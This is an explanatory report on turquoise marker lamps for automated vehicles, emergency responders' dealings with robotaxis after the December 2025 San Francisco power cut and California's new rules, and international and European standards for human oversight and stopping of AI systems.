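A task force under GRE, the WP.29 working party on lighting, is handling the UN's negotiations on the lamp. In October 2023, Germany and OICA, the international association of carmakers, showed GRE a test car whose turquoise lamps followed both J3134 and the Chinese draft of the time (GlobalAutoRegs' *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps* (2023)). Two years later, France, Japan and the European parts suppliers' association backed lamps visible from every side, so that they would serve pedestrians as well as the police. Japan also wanted the lamp rules ready by mid-2026, when WP.29 expected to finish its regulation on automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE J3134 Automated Driving System (ADS) marker lamp* (2025)). WP.29 adopted that text, Regulation 185, in June 2026, but the lamp rules were still a draft.

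*ADS marker lamps* (2026) contains draft specifications dated 1 June from GTB, an international group of vehicle lighting experts. It requires front and rear lamps on cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Side lamps are mandatory or optional depending on the vehicle's length. The lamps must be at least 250 mm above the ground.

The draft sets brightness in candela, a measure of how strongly a lamp shines in a given direction. A front lamp must give 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 at night, and a rear lamp 20 to 120 by day and 4 to 42 at night. Because the day and night ranges overlap, a front lamp with a constant 100 candela would be acceptable at any hour on these figures alone. GTB later pointed out that the front lamp could not easily replace a daytime running lamp, which needs at least 400 candela.

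The lamps come on automatically when the car is fully in automated mode, and GTB's draft prohibits manual switching. Otherwise, a driver could turn the lamps on to look at a phone without attracting police attention, or turn them off to avoid being noticed by other drivers. The ban does not cover lamps that an owner buys and fits separately, so China's conclusions from its survey include enforcement against unauthorised installation.

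NTSEL's proposal of 7 September matches the June draft on front and rear lamps but makes side lamps optional on every vehicle. It also covers trailers towed by automated vehicles. The light would not flash or change brightness, except to dim at night. GRE had still been considering whether to allow a pulsating light. Indoor tests in Japan that simulated night-time suggest a steady light may be better, because people found a blue-green lamp more annoying and dazzling, and had more trouble perceiving the turn signal, when the lamp was too bright or pulsed too quickly.

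NTSEL would let manufacturers combine the marker lamp with a turn signal, as long as the marker goes dark on the side that is signaling. A car signaling left would then show turquoise only on its right.

That may not suit the United States. NHTSA's proposal would have all of a car's turquoise lamps switch on and off together, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Otomobillere yeni aydınlatma rengi*. A manufacturer could probably meet both rules by giving up the combined design and fitting a separate lamp that stays lit beside the turn signal.

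NHTSA would make the lamps optional and regulate only the manufacturers that fit them. Each car with the lamps would need one or two at each end and on each side, at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* adds that the lamps could not be brighter than the parking lights. They would turn off when a person has to watch the road again, so they could not be used with lane-keeping assistance or cruise control.

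| | GTB, June | NTSEL, September | NHTSA, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front and rear lamps | Mandatory | Recommended | Required only if the maker fits marker lamps |
| Side lamps | Mandatory or optional, depending on length | Optional | Required only if the maker fits marker lamps |
| Brightness | Separate ranges for day and night | Steady, but dimmer at night | Steady, and no brighter than the parking lights |

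The UN's draft regulation has moved towards the American approach. A version from September, which the task force treated as work in progress, sets installation requirements for the lamps "if fitted". Under an optional rule, people could still trust a lit turquoise lamp, which would help an officer who sees a driver reading. But a pedestrian could not conclude that a car without lit lamps has a human driver, because it might be driving itself without having any lamps.

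### A lamp that some countries could forbid

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic includes rules on vehicle lights that were written long before anyone proposed a turquoise lamp. In a 2026 status report to GRE, the task force GRE TF AVSR listed a possible conflict with the convention as an open question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026), Japan had submitted a paper on the subject to the task force's March meeting, which left several technical issues unresolved.

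To get around this problem, the task force's chair proposed a footnote saying that the regulation does not prevent countries from prohibiting the lamps, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps*. The car would have to keep the lamps off in any country that does not allow them, even while it is driving itself. Countries could then agree on how the lamp is built without agreeing that anyone should use it, much as European railways share an override button but set their own limits for it.

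The drafts differ on whether the lamp should be lit in countries that permit it but do not require it. Under the chair's wording, the lamp comes on wherever the law allows it. Another proposal would switch it on only where the law requires it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under that proposal, when an automated lorry crosses from a country that requires the lamp into one that only permits it, the lamp goes out at the border instead of staying on, and drivers behind may think that a person has taken over the driving.

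GRE discussed the first full draft of the regulation at its session in October 2026 but did not adopt it. Japan wanted to finish without delay. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the colour itself and suggested consulting WP.1, the forum for traffic rules. The Commission's doubts matter because the EU votes on UN vehicle regulations for its member states, which together have more than enough votes to block one. The chair of GRE asked the task force to continue and prepare an official document for the next session.

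The agenda for the task force's meeting on 26 November included GRE's reaction, China's survey and several papers from GTB. One of the GTB papers deals with heavy trailers, which Japan, France and OICA wanted the regulation to cover. GTB suggests foldable reflective markers on the sides and rear that need no electricity and would fit any trailer. This would be convenient for a haulier whose automated lorry pulls a different trailer every day. But if a person took over the driving halfway, the lamps on the lorry would go out while the markers on the trailer stayed visible until someone folded them away.

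## Emergency responders and robotaxis from several companies

A marker lamp can show a firefighter that a car is driving itself, but the firefighter also needs a way to override the car and move it if it blocks a fire engine. Firefighters don't own the robotaxis they need to override or work for the operators, and they may encounter a different company's car on the next call.

San Francisco had this problem before California changed its law. In a press release distributed by Public (2024), the office of state legislator Phil Ting listed cases in which driverless cars had hampered firefighters at several scenes and driven into crime scenes. Ting's Assembly Bill 1777 became law in September 2024, but a large power cut occurred before its emergency requirements began to apply in July 2026.

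### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stalled in the road.

The city's own records appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a submission to the state commission that oversees robotaxi services. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a fifth of the reports mentioned emergency services, and a quarter mentioned more than one car. In seven, a stalled Waymo blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The true figures are probably higher, because city staff prioritized responding to the emergency over filing reports.

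Waymo told the commission that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area and that they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or almost twice per car on average. In 96% of cases, the car later continued its journey. In the rest, which SFCTA puts at 63 or more, someone had to retrieve the car.

Fire department records identify three cases in which a Waymo car held up an emergency crew:

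- At the substation itself, firefighters had to move a car to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At a fire near Grant Avenue, a car blocked the street and an additional fire crew could not get through. A dispatcher phoned Waymo at 5:43 and another was still on hold at 5:53.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the commission the company's cars had obstructed responders in a "small number of instances". The records support this, although one late ambulance can do more harm than hundreds of stalled cars elsewhere. The city also accepts that it can't fully separate the cars' effect from the power cut's.

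Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the San Francisco power cut. Waymo had set up its confirmation process during early deployment and was adapting it to a larger fleet, Roy (2025) reported in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Remote help works well when a few cars need it at a time. A power cut can cause hundreds of cars to request help at once, and the San Francisco one also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

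Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Some people may have reported cars late. Still, suspending a service doesn't clear the cars already stuck in the road, and a stopped car isn't in a safe state if it is blocking an ambulance.

### Getting hold of the company

According to SFMTA, firefighters who find a driverless car in their way may first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. The company's staff may be able to move the car remotely. If they can't, they may release control so that a firefighter can move it, which means that manual override under this procedure also requires a response from the company.

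During the power cut, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the dispatchers spent most of this time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

The power cut doesn't fully explain the delays. In June 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting effective help, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

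### A separate guide for each car

Companies publish guides that tell responders how to approach a car, keep it still and cut its power. 9to5Google (2019) described Waymo's guide to its Chrysler minivans. Responders had to keep at least one door open until they had disconnected the power or put the car in manual mode by pressing a combination of buttons on the steering wheel. An extra 12-volt battery in the boot provided backup power for the self-driving equipment.

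Waymo's next guides covered a different car, the Jaguar I-PACE. The *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) and the *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) both include material from Jaguar Land Rover's instructions for responders. The 2025 guide, which the Texas public safety department has posted online, has separate pages on disconnecting the 12-volt battery, disconnecting the high-voltage battery, preventing the car from rolling away, and places where rescuers must not cut.

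The steps can therefore change with the model of car, even within one company. They have to change more for a vehicle such as Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel and so no steering-wheel buttons. Police in Texas and California can learn from very similar guides because both deal with the same Waymo car, but an officer in a city with two operators may have to learn two quite different procedures.

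IoT M2M Council's *Waymo helps first responders deal with self-driving cars* describes an online course from Waymo and a web page where the association of state highway safety offices links to separate material from Zoox and Aurora, a self-driving lorry company. Waymo claims to have trained more than 35,000 responders in person at over 150 agencies. This training is substantial, but it covers only one company's cars, and people forget procedures they seldom use. When Waymo started operating in Culver City, near Los Angeles, the Culver City Police Department's bulletin *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024) referred officers to a guidebook in the watch commander's office. An officer standing beside a stalled car would have had to remember the instructions or call someone who could read them out.

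California now specifies what these guides must contain. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, written by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), each company has to explain how to:

- identify the car and approach it safely
- tell whether it is in automated mode, switch that mode off, and check that it is off
- disconnect the power
- help passengers get out
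- move or tow the car off the road.

Companies must review their guides at least once a year. Two companies can cover every item on this list with entirely different steps.

### What California requires since July 2026

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of the rules on 28 April 2026. Their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The Vehicle Code section added by Assembly Bill 1777 took effect the same day. The table summarises that section, as published by FindLaw. The DMV's rules repeat that section's main duties for test cars and, in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, for commercial robotaxis.

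| Subject | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | A person answers within 30 seconds | A common number for all companies |
| Voice link on the car | It reaches a person within 30 seconds | Its position, appearance and way of working |
| Remote staff | They can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as directed | How soon the car must move |
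| Override in the car | If there is one, police and firefighters get access and training | Whether to fit one, and its design |
| Order to leave or avoid an area | The company directs its fleet to comply within two minutes | How soon the cars must be gone |

These are mostly functional requirements, and the 30-second limit on answering calls should make a real difference. If Waymo had met it in December, the dispatchers would have waited no more than 15 and a half minutes across all 31 calls. The limit might not have helped the delayed ambulance much, though, because the law sets no deadline for clearing the road. Staff first asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28, and at 5:55 they called again to ask when its field team would arrive.

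The wording on remote staff has another possible gap. The statute puts "or" between the three things they must be able to do, so a company might argue that being able to immobilise the car is enough. That ability would be useless to an ambulance crew behind a car that has already stopped. The legislature probably didn't intend this reading, but the DMV's rules use the same "or".

A car that has already stalled may also be unable to obey an order to leave an area, which the law calls an emergency geofencing message. At 5:32 p.m. and again at 5:37, city dispatchers sent companies a message to avoid the Grant Avenue fire. Under the new law, Waymo would have had to relay the first message by 5:34, which would help with cars that are still moving. Under the California DMV announcement, which is firmer than the statute, cars inside the area must leave, no others may enter, and a company whose cars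 break the rule may have its permit restricted or suspended.

Responders can identify the area by address, junction or coordinates, using any common means of communication. They decide how long the order lasts. The DMV changed an earlier draft of the rules after SFMTA objected that it conflicted with the statute on this point. But a fire department must first notify each company that it wants to send such orders, and the company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to explain how to send them, so a department that waits until an earthquake to give notice will be too late.

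The DMV also weakened its proposals on manual control. An earlier draft would have required remote staff to be able to let an official move the car. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says stakeholders thought this went beyond the statute and doubted that makers of purpose-built vehicles could comply. The final rule on remote staff applies this requirement only to cars that have an override system. For those cars, the law gives police and firefighters access to the system but does not mention ambulance crews, who can still use the phone line and the voice link.

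The statute exempts most lorries over 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) from the requirements for a voice link and access to an override, but still requires the phone line.

### Knowing that the car will stay still

A firefighter who has stopped a car needs to know that it won't start again while somebody is kneeling in front of it. On a factory machine, the latched emergency stop button shows that the machine will stay stopped. The DMV had proposed a robotaxi indicator that responders could read from outside and that showed when the car would stay stopped. It dropped both features after industry objections, and SFMTA protested that this would make responders' work more dangerous. The final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin to show that the automated system is on.

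Some cars may also have turquoise marker lamps, in which case the company's guide must describe them. But a lit lamp doesn't show whether a car stopped at a fire scene is about to move.

An outside signal need not reveal anything about how a company's software works, and it would be useful even if responders could not control the car. The DMV seems to have conceded more here than it had to.

### Should every robotaxi have the same manual control?

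A common control on the car would let a crew act without waiting for the company. It would still work when the company's phone line was busy or the network was down, and fire departments could teach one procedure for every make. The DMV requires companies to monitor their cars over a redundant communications network and explain what happens if the link fails. This should help with ordinary faults, but a major earthquake could bring down the backup too.

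A stop button on the outside of the car would do little to solve the fire department's problem. In all three of its cases from December, the car had already stopped and the crew needed it to move. A button would still be useful for stopping a car that is creeping towards a fire hose, and it would probably add little risk of tampering, since anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. But a passenger fleeing an attacker would be less safe if the attacker could immobilise the car with one press.

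A control that moves the car is more dangerous. A thief could use it to steal the car, and an untrained person could drive it into the crew. If the car has no steering wheel, the control might only release the brakes so that people can push it, which is risky on San Francisco's hills. Access would have to be limited to responders, perhaps with a key. A single key for all companies would be quick to use and easy to teach, but a stolen copy would work in every robotaxi in the state. If each company had its own key, a fire engine would have to carry all of them. A one-time code from the company would be more secure, but the crew would have to phone for it.

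Remote help is better than a manual control for most incidents. Remote staff can see through the car's cameras, the car can often drive itself out of the way, and firefighters can get on with their work. Remote help is least dependable in a disaster, when the most cars need help and communications are worst. A locked manual control makes sense as a backup for those cases, although companies with purpose-built vehicles would need time to design one.

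Some features could be standardized across companies without settling this dispute. The law already requires a voice link on each car, so California could require the same symbol and position for it on every make. The state could also set up one emergency number that connects callers to the right company. Neither change would affect how the cars drive, and a police officer could use both features without having read a guide.

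San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, discuss them with local agencies and test them in joint exercises. Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, academics who study automated vehicle safety, told Roy that operators should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

To plan properly, the city would need to know where Waymo's cars stalled and for how long. Waymo reported those details to the state commission but claimed they were confidential, so SFMTA could not compare the stoppages with the locations of fire stations, hospitals and evacuation routes.

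## International and European standards for human oversight of AI

Unlike California's emergency rules, which cover one kind of vehicle, two families of standards cover almost any kind of AI system, from software that sorts job applications to software that balances an electricity grid. ISO and IEC write one family for international use, and CEN and CENELEC write the other to support the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee and stop certain systems.

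### The states of an AI system

ISO and IEC published the Technical Specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200) in April 2024. It deals with controllability, the property of an AI system that lets an external controller intervene in how it works.

To be controllable under TS 8200, a system must show the controller what state it is in, and it must accept and carry out instructions that move it from one state to another. A state is a stage of operation, such as idle, running or halted. Each state should mean something to the business, last long enough to be tested, and be reachable through defined operations.

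Suppose a company receives 600 applications for 60 interview places. An AI system scores them all, then emails an invitation to the 60 highest scorers and a rejection to the other 540. (The system and its figures are invented.) Its designers might give it five states:

| State | What happens | What normally ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | The system waits | A recruiter starts the screening |
| Screening | The system scores applications | Every application has a score, so the system moves to Sending |
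| Sending | The system emails the results | The last email has gone, so the system returns to Ready |
| Manual | A recruiter decides, and the system only displays applications | The recruiter hands control back |
| Halted | Scoring and emails stop, and all records stay intact | A recruiter restarts the system |

A recruiter can switch from Screening or Sending to Manual, and from any state to Halted. A mail server failure also forces the system into Halted. TS 8200 describes the same three triggers: an instruction from a controller, a condition the system detects itself, and an outside event.

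TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or a loss of control. It classifies all other states, including uncertain ones, as unsafe. A halted system is therefore in a safe state only if any unsent emails stay unsent and no application expires during the halt.

According to ISO/IEC, a system can also fail at its job and still be in a safe state. Their example is a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. A European regulator might disagree that this is safe, since CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, even when the effect is only economic.

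The worst case is what TS 8200 calls an out of control state, in which the system can't receive or carry out instructions. If a recruiter loses connection to an AI system while its server keeps sending emails, the stop button on the recruiter's screen does nothing, like the stop button on a wireless control panel that has lost contact with its machine.

Designers can't list every state of a deep learning system, because nobody can determine all its possible outputs in advance. ISO/IEC acknowledge this, but they treat the control functions as a separate system from the AI. This separation makes the AI easier to stop. The recruiter's stop control, for example, can act on the program that sends the emails, so it works regardless of what the model would have done next.

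TS 8200 is weaker on status signals. It recommends that "qualified stakeholders" be able to observe each state through technical means such as logs. A system meets this recommendation if an engineer can read the log, even if the recruiter sees only a progress bar.

### What it costs to take over

TS 8200 defines a control point as any part of the interface where somebody can apply a control, such as a switch or a software function. The control points that serve a particular purpose form a span of control. ISO 13850 uses "span of control" for the section of machinery that an emergency stop covers, so a factory engineer could easily misread the term in TS 8200.

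A transfer of control has two steps. One controller releases a set of control points (disengagement), and another takes them over (engagement), possibly with a confirmation. The transfer itself doesn't change what the system does, so a recruiter who has just taken over still has to give an instruction.

Suppose the recruitment system sends two emails a second, so that all 600 take five minutes. After the first minute, a recruiter notices that it has misread foreign degrees. If she needs 30 seconds to log in, request control and receive confirmation, another 60 emails go out. TS 8200 counts such emails, as external effects, in the cost of control, along with time, energy and materials. It has separate clauses on estimating the cost of a control action and the cost of a transfer of control.

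The obvious remedy is to let the overseer stop the system first and take over afterwards. An emergency stop on a machine works this way, since people can press it without first becoming the machine's operator. A company may still want to limit who can halt its recruitment, but it can check the overseer's identity when she starts work instead of when she needs to stop the system.

During a transfer, the system may also be unable to determine whether the recruiter is ready, and she may not know whether the email on her screen has been sent. TS 8200 defines an atomic operation as one that happens either completely or not at all. If the designers make sending and recording each email as close to a single atomic operation as they can, she should be able to trust the list of people the company has emailed.

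Under TS 8200, a system can return to its original state when a transition fails, and either try again or stay there. This makes sense for a failed start, but anyone designing a stop needs to take care with it. After a failed stop, the original state is the one the recruiter was trying to end, so the emails would carry on.

### Guidance for the people who oversee AI

The controller in TS 8200 can be a person or "another external agent", such as a second program that halts the first. A company could therefore follow TS 8200 closely without giving any employee a usable stop button.

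The draft of ISO/IEC 42105, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), is subtitled "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems". The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes the standard's scope as human control and monitoring of AI systems. The standard fits fairly well with TS 8200, which calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The system needs a stop that works, and the organisation then needs somebody with the knowledge, time and authority to use it.

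As guidance, 42105 contains recommendations rather than requirements, so a company can't fail to comply with it as it can with ISO 13850. The committee probably had little choice, because the text has to suit hospitals, banks and factories in countries with different laws, and a requirement that fits all of them would have to be very general. A separate ISO/IEC project, *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*, is meant to include requirements for organisations, but it only joined the committee's work programme in June 2026.

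National bodies voted on the draft of 42105 until 19 February 2026. ETUC calls this the final ballot, although technical changes would require another. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed 42105 as under development in July. It is unclear whether ISO and IEC have published it since.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes two groups. The first is products, or safety components of products, already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. The second is stand-alone uses in listed areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Sifting CVs is a high-risk purpose, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case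 a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. A company therefore can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having a recruiter approve every decision.

Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware that they may be tempted to trust it too much. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements are functional, so any procedure with the same effect as a stop button will do.

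The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, sets out what each must do.

The provider has to design an interface through which people can oversee the system, build in limits that the system can't override, and help overseers decide when and how to intervene. It also has to document the oversight measures and write instructions for use. The deployer has to follow those instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend use if a risk or malfunction appears.

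In the recruitment example, the software company must give the employer a stop function that works. The employer owes it to applicants to assign a recruiter who knows where that function is and may use it without asking the head of sales. If either company fails, the other's work is of little use.

According to Data Protection Report, an employer can unintentionally become a provider by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose or by building its own agent to sift CVs. It then has to design the stop mechanism itself, and employers that build agents this way may well not know they have this duty.

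### How much time a person has to react

The European standards bodies are turning Article 14 into more detailed requirements in prEN 18229-3, a 29-page draft. DIN, Germany's national standards body, gives the draft's full table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

The draft ties oversight to risk management. It has clauses on identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", and choosing and documenting measures. This order is sensible because the time available to react determines which kinds of oversight can work.

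The recruitment system sends its rejections within minutes, though nothing requires it to. If the employer wanted a recruiter to read all 540 rejected applications first, at three minutes each, the reading would take 27 hours, or four and a half days at six hours a day. The provider could design the system to hold rejections for a week to allow time for this. A one-day hold would look like human oversight, but the recruiter would not have time to read most of the applications.

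If software has to disconnect part of an electricity grid within a fraction of a second to prevent a wider failure, no operator can approve the decision in time. The draft has a clause on the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, presumably because providers would otherwise have to promise something impossible or ignore the problem. For such a system, people could set limits beforehand and review the results afterwards. Because providers might claim infeasibility when a slower design would have been possible, the clause's effect depends heavily on how strictly the final text defines the term.

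The draft then lists three kinds of oversight measure:

- **Retrospective review:** a recruiter checks decisions after the system has made them.
- **Alert-triggered intervention:** the system calls a recruiter if, say, its rejection rate for one university suddenly doubles.
- **Continuous monitoring:** a recruiter watches the decisions as they happen.

Reviewing a sample saves time but misses many errors. Suppose the system has wrongly rejected 11 of the 540 applicants. A recruiter who reads a random tenth of the rejections needs less than three hours, but will find only one of the 11 on average, and has a 31% chance of finding none. Sampling is much better for detecting a widespread fault, such as a misread qualification, than for finding individual applicants who were wrongly rejected.

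Alerts take less time than constant watching, but they depend on designers anticipating what could go wrong. They can also become too frequent, as they have in hospitals. The draft has a clause headed "Overload and conflict", which probably deals with overseers who receive more alerts than they can handle.

Deployers can carry out some measures. The draft limits how much risk the provider may leave to them and covers the notifications that deployers set up. Without a limit, a provider could sell a system with no useful controls and rely on warnings in the manual.

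### Disregard, override, reverse and safe state

The draft gives the overseer, whom it calls the designated person, four functions. The table applies them to the recruitment system.

| Function | What the recruiter does | What happens to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignores an applicant's score and reads the application herself | It keeps the score and continues |
| Override | Changes a rejection to an invitation before the email goes out | It acts on her decision and continues with the others |
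| Reverse | Withdraws a rejection that has already gone out and restores the application | It undoes an earlier result as far as possible |
| Safe-state transition | Halts the system because it is misreading foreign degrees | It holds all unsent emails and preserves the applications |

The ability to disregard an AI system's output is the easiest function to build and the easiest to undermine. If recruitment software sorts applications by score, a recruiter reads the highest-scoring ones first even when she is trying to ignore the scores. A button that hides the scores would help more than an instruction to disregard them.

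Overriding one decision doesn't correct the fault that caused it. If the recruiter reverses the rejection of one applicant with a foreign degree, the system may reject the next one for the same reason. An interface that counts her overrides and shows what they have in common could help her judge when to stop the whole system.

Reversal is the function most likely to fail in practice. The recruiter can send an apology, but the applicant may have taken another job, or all 60 interviews may be over. TS 8200 says of AI in general that some changes to the outside world can't be undone. Holding the rejections for a week is therefore more useful than a good reversal function, because overriding an unsent email takes almost no effort.

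People also need records to reverse a system's decisions. CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, would require a system that can cause irreversible harm to keep its logs until people can identify the harm and establish its cause. For example, a rejected job applicant might need months to discover that a hiring system misread her degree. If the employer deletes the logs after 30 days, nobody can find out who else the error affected.

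The fourth function depends on what "safe" means for the particular system. Cutting the power to the recruitment server would stop the emails, but it could lose half-finished records or let a deadline pass for people with pending applications. Engineers face a similar choice when they decide whether an emergency stop should cut a machine's power at once. For the recruitment system, a safe stop would hold the emails and keep the records, which the provider can build in. It would also extend the deadline and tell a named person to take over, which the employer has to arrange.

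### Overseers who trust the system too much

All four functions depend on the recruiter noticing that something is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly.

The hospital cases give some idea of the problem. Anaesthetists in one study ignored 48% of audible alarms, though often with good reason, and staff in Zurich misjudged the new medium-priority alarm 38% of the time. These figures measure responses to alarms, so they don't show how often people miss errors in an AI system's decisions.

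An overseer's record can also look excellent when the oversight is worthless. If 11 of the 540 rejections are wrong, a recruiter who approves them all without reading them is right 98% of the time but catches none of the errors. She also learns that checking is nearly always a waste of effort, which makes her less likely to check next month.

The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The second matters more, because a recruiter can know about the bias and still approve everything at five o'clock on a Friday. A useful test would plant known errors. The provider could give two groups of recruiters the same 200 applications, of which the system has wrongly rejected 20, and show the system's decisions to only one group. If the recruiters who see no decisions rescue 16 of the 20 and the others rescue 9, the system's advice has cost seven applicants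 their interviews. (These numbers are invented too.)

Such a test would also let providers compare interfaces. Reviewers might overturn more mistaken rejections if the interface shows the reasons for a rejection rather than only a score, or fewer if the reasons sound convincing when they are wrong. Providers have a commercial reason to avoid a hard test, so the standard would have to specify how many errors to plant and what result is needed to pass.

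The strictest measures apply to remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. According to VDE, the AI Act prohibits acting on certain identifications unless at least two competent people have verified them separately, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five and they work independently, both will confirm only one in 25. If both see the same high confidence score from the system, or the second sees the first one's answer, they are likely to make the same mistakes. The draft has one clause on keeping reviewers independent and another on technical measures to stop the system from releasing unreviewed identifications.

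In recruitment, a similar lock could block a rejection until a recruiter had opened the application. The recruiter could still open it without reading it, so the system would need tests with planted errors as well as the lock.

### No common button

Neither family of standards specifies a common symbol, control or message. In TS 8200, a control point can be anything from a physical switch to a software function, and its two annexes contain sample test documents. Because ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance, it could recommend a common control but not require one.

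The European draft covers its four functions in about two pages, under a heading that begins "Functional requirements". Its only annex covers how the text corresponds to the AI Act, whereas the medical alarm standard has a binding annex of symbols.

One recruitment system could therefore have a red "Stop" button on every page and another a "Pause campaign" option three menus down, and both might comply. A recruiter who changed employers would have to learn where the new system's control is. A recruiter at an agency that uses both systems might look for the red button in the one that doesn't have it, while that system kept sending emails.

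This matters less than on an escalator, since the employer has to train its overseers. A single form would also be hard to choose for standards that apply to every sector, because a red button might suit a recruiter's screen but not a control room that already has dozens of them.

The committee could still standardise the labels. If every product labelled the functions "disregard", "override", "reverse" and "stop", and gave each label the same effect, a new user would at least know what to look for in the menus or the manual. This would hardly restrict software design, though the words would need translating and testing in each language. The draft already separates the functions, which is harder than naming them.

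The draft gives its functions to designated persons, so applicants have no control over the system. An applicant who suspects that it has misread her degree can only contact the employer and hope that a person answers. A standard way to request human review of one's own application would be more reasonable than letting every applicant halt the system, which would be unreasonable, but it would be a different kind of interface from those in the draft.

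### Why Europe wrote its own text

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the two organizations' joint AI committee, JTC 21, adopts ISO/IEC standards where it can and writes its own standards to support EU law and values. Its work on the AI Act responds to a formal request from the European Commission (M/593, later amended by M/613).

A harmonised standard needs requirements that providers can comply with and an authority can check. Guidance such as ISO/IEC 42105 can't supply these well. TS 8200 doesn't fit either, because it doesn't require the controller to be human and its credit example treats a wrongful refusal as safe.

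JTC 21 has taken the same practical approach to other subjects. ETUC reports that Europe was preparing to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, but did not intend to harmonise it. A separate European text, EN 18286, covers the AI Act's requirements for quality management. For logging, ISO/IEC and the Europeans developed a text together, which ETUC expected to support at least part of the Act if the Commission agreed. Europe therefore seems to have a separate text on oversight more because the international one did not fit the law than because it generally prefers European standards.

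The European Standard may still be adopted outside the EU. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, and their rules provide for members to adopt a European Standard unchanged as a national standard. The British standard could therefore include the same four functions, although the AI Act would not apply to a British provider's sales in Britain.

### A faster procedure and later deadlines

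In February 2026, a single draft, prEN 18229-1, still covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the working group had already sent its final version to the Commission. In March, the Serbian standards body listed a third part on transparency and human oversight (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). By the end of May, Part 1 covered logging, Part 2 covered transparency and Part 3 covered human oversight.

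The split probably helped the easier subjects move ahead. CEN and CENELEC submitted the logging draft for enquiry on 28 May. DIN published the oversight draft for comment on 7 August.

The whole programme was already late by October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the package exceptional. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments before the enquiry. If a draft passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition.

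The last of these measures could affect interfaces directly. If several countries approved the oversight draft but asked for common labels on the four functions, under the fast procedure the labels could not be added until a second edition. By then, providers would have built products around the first.

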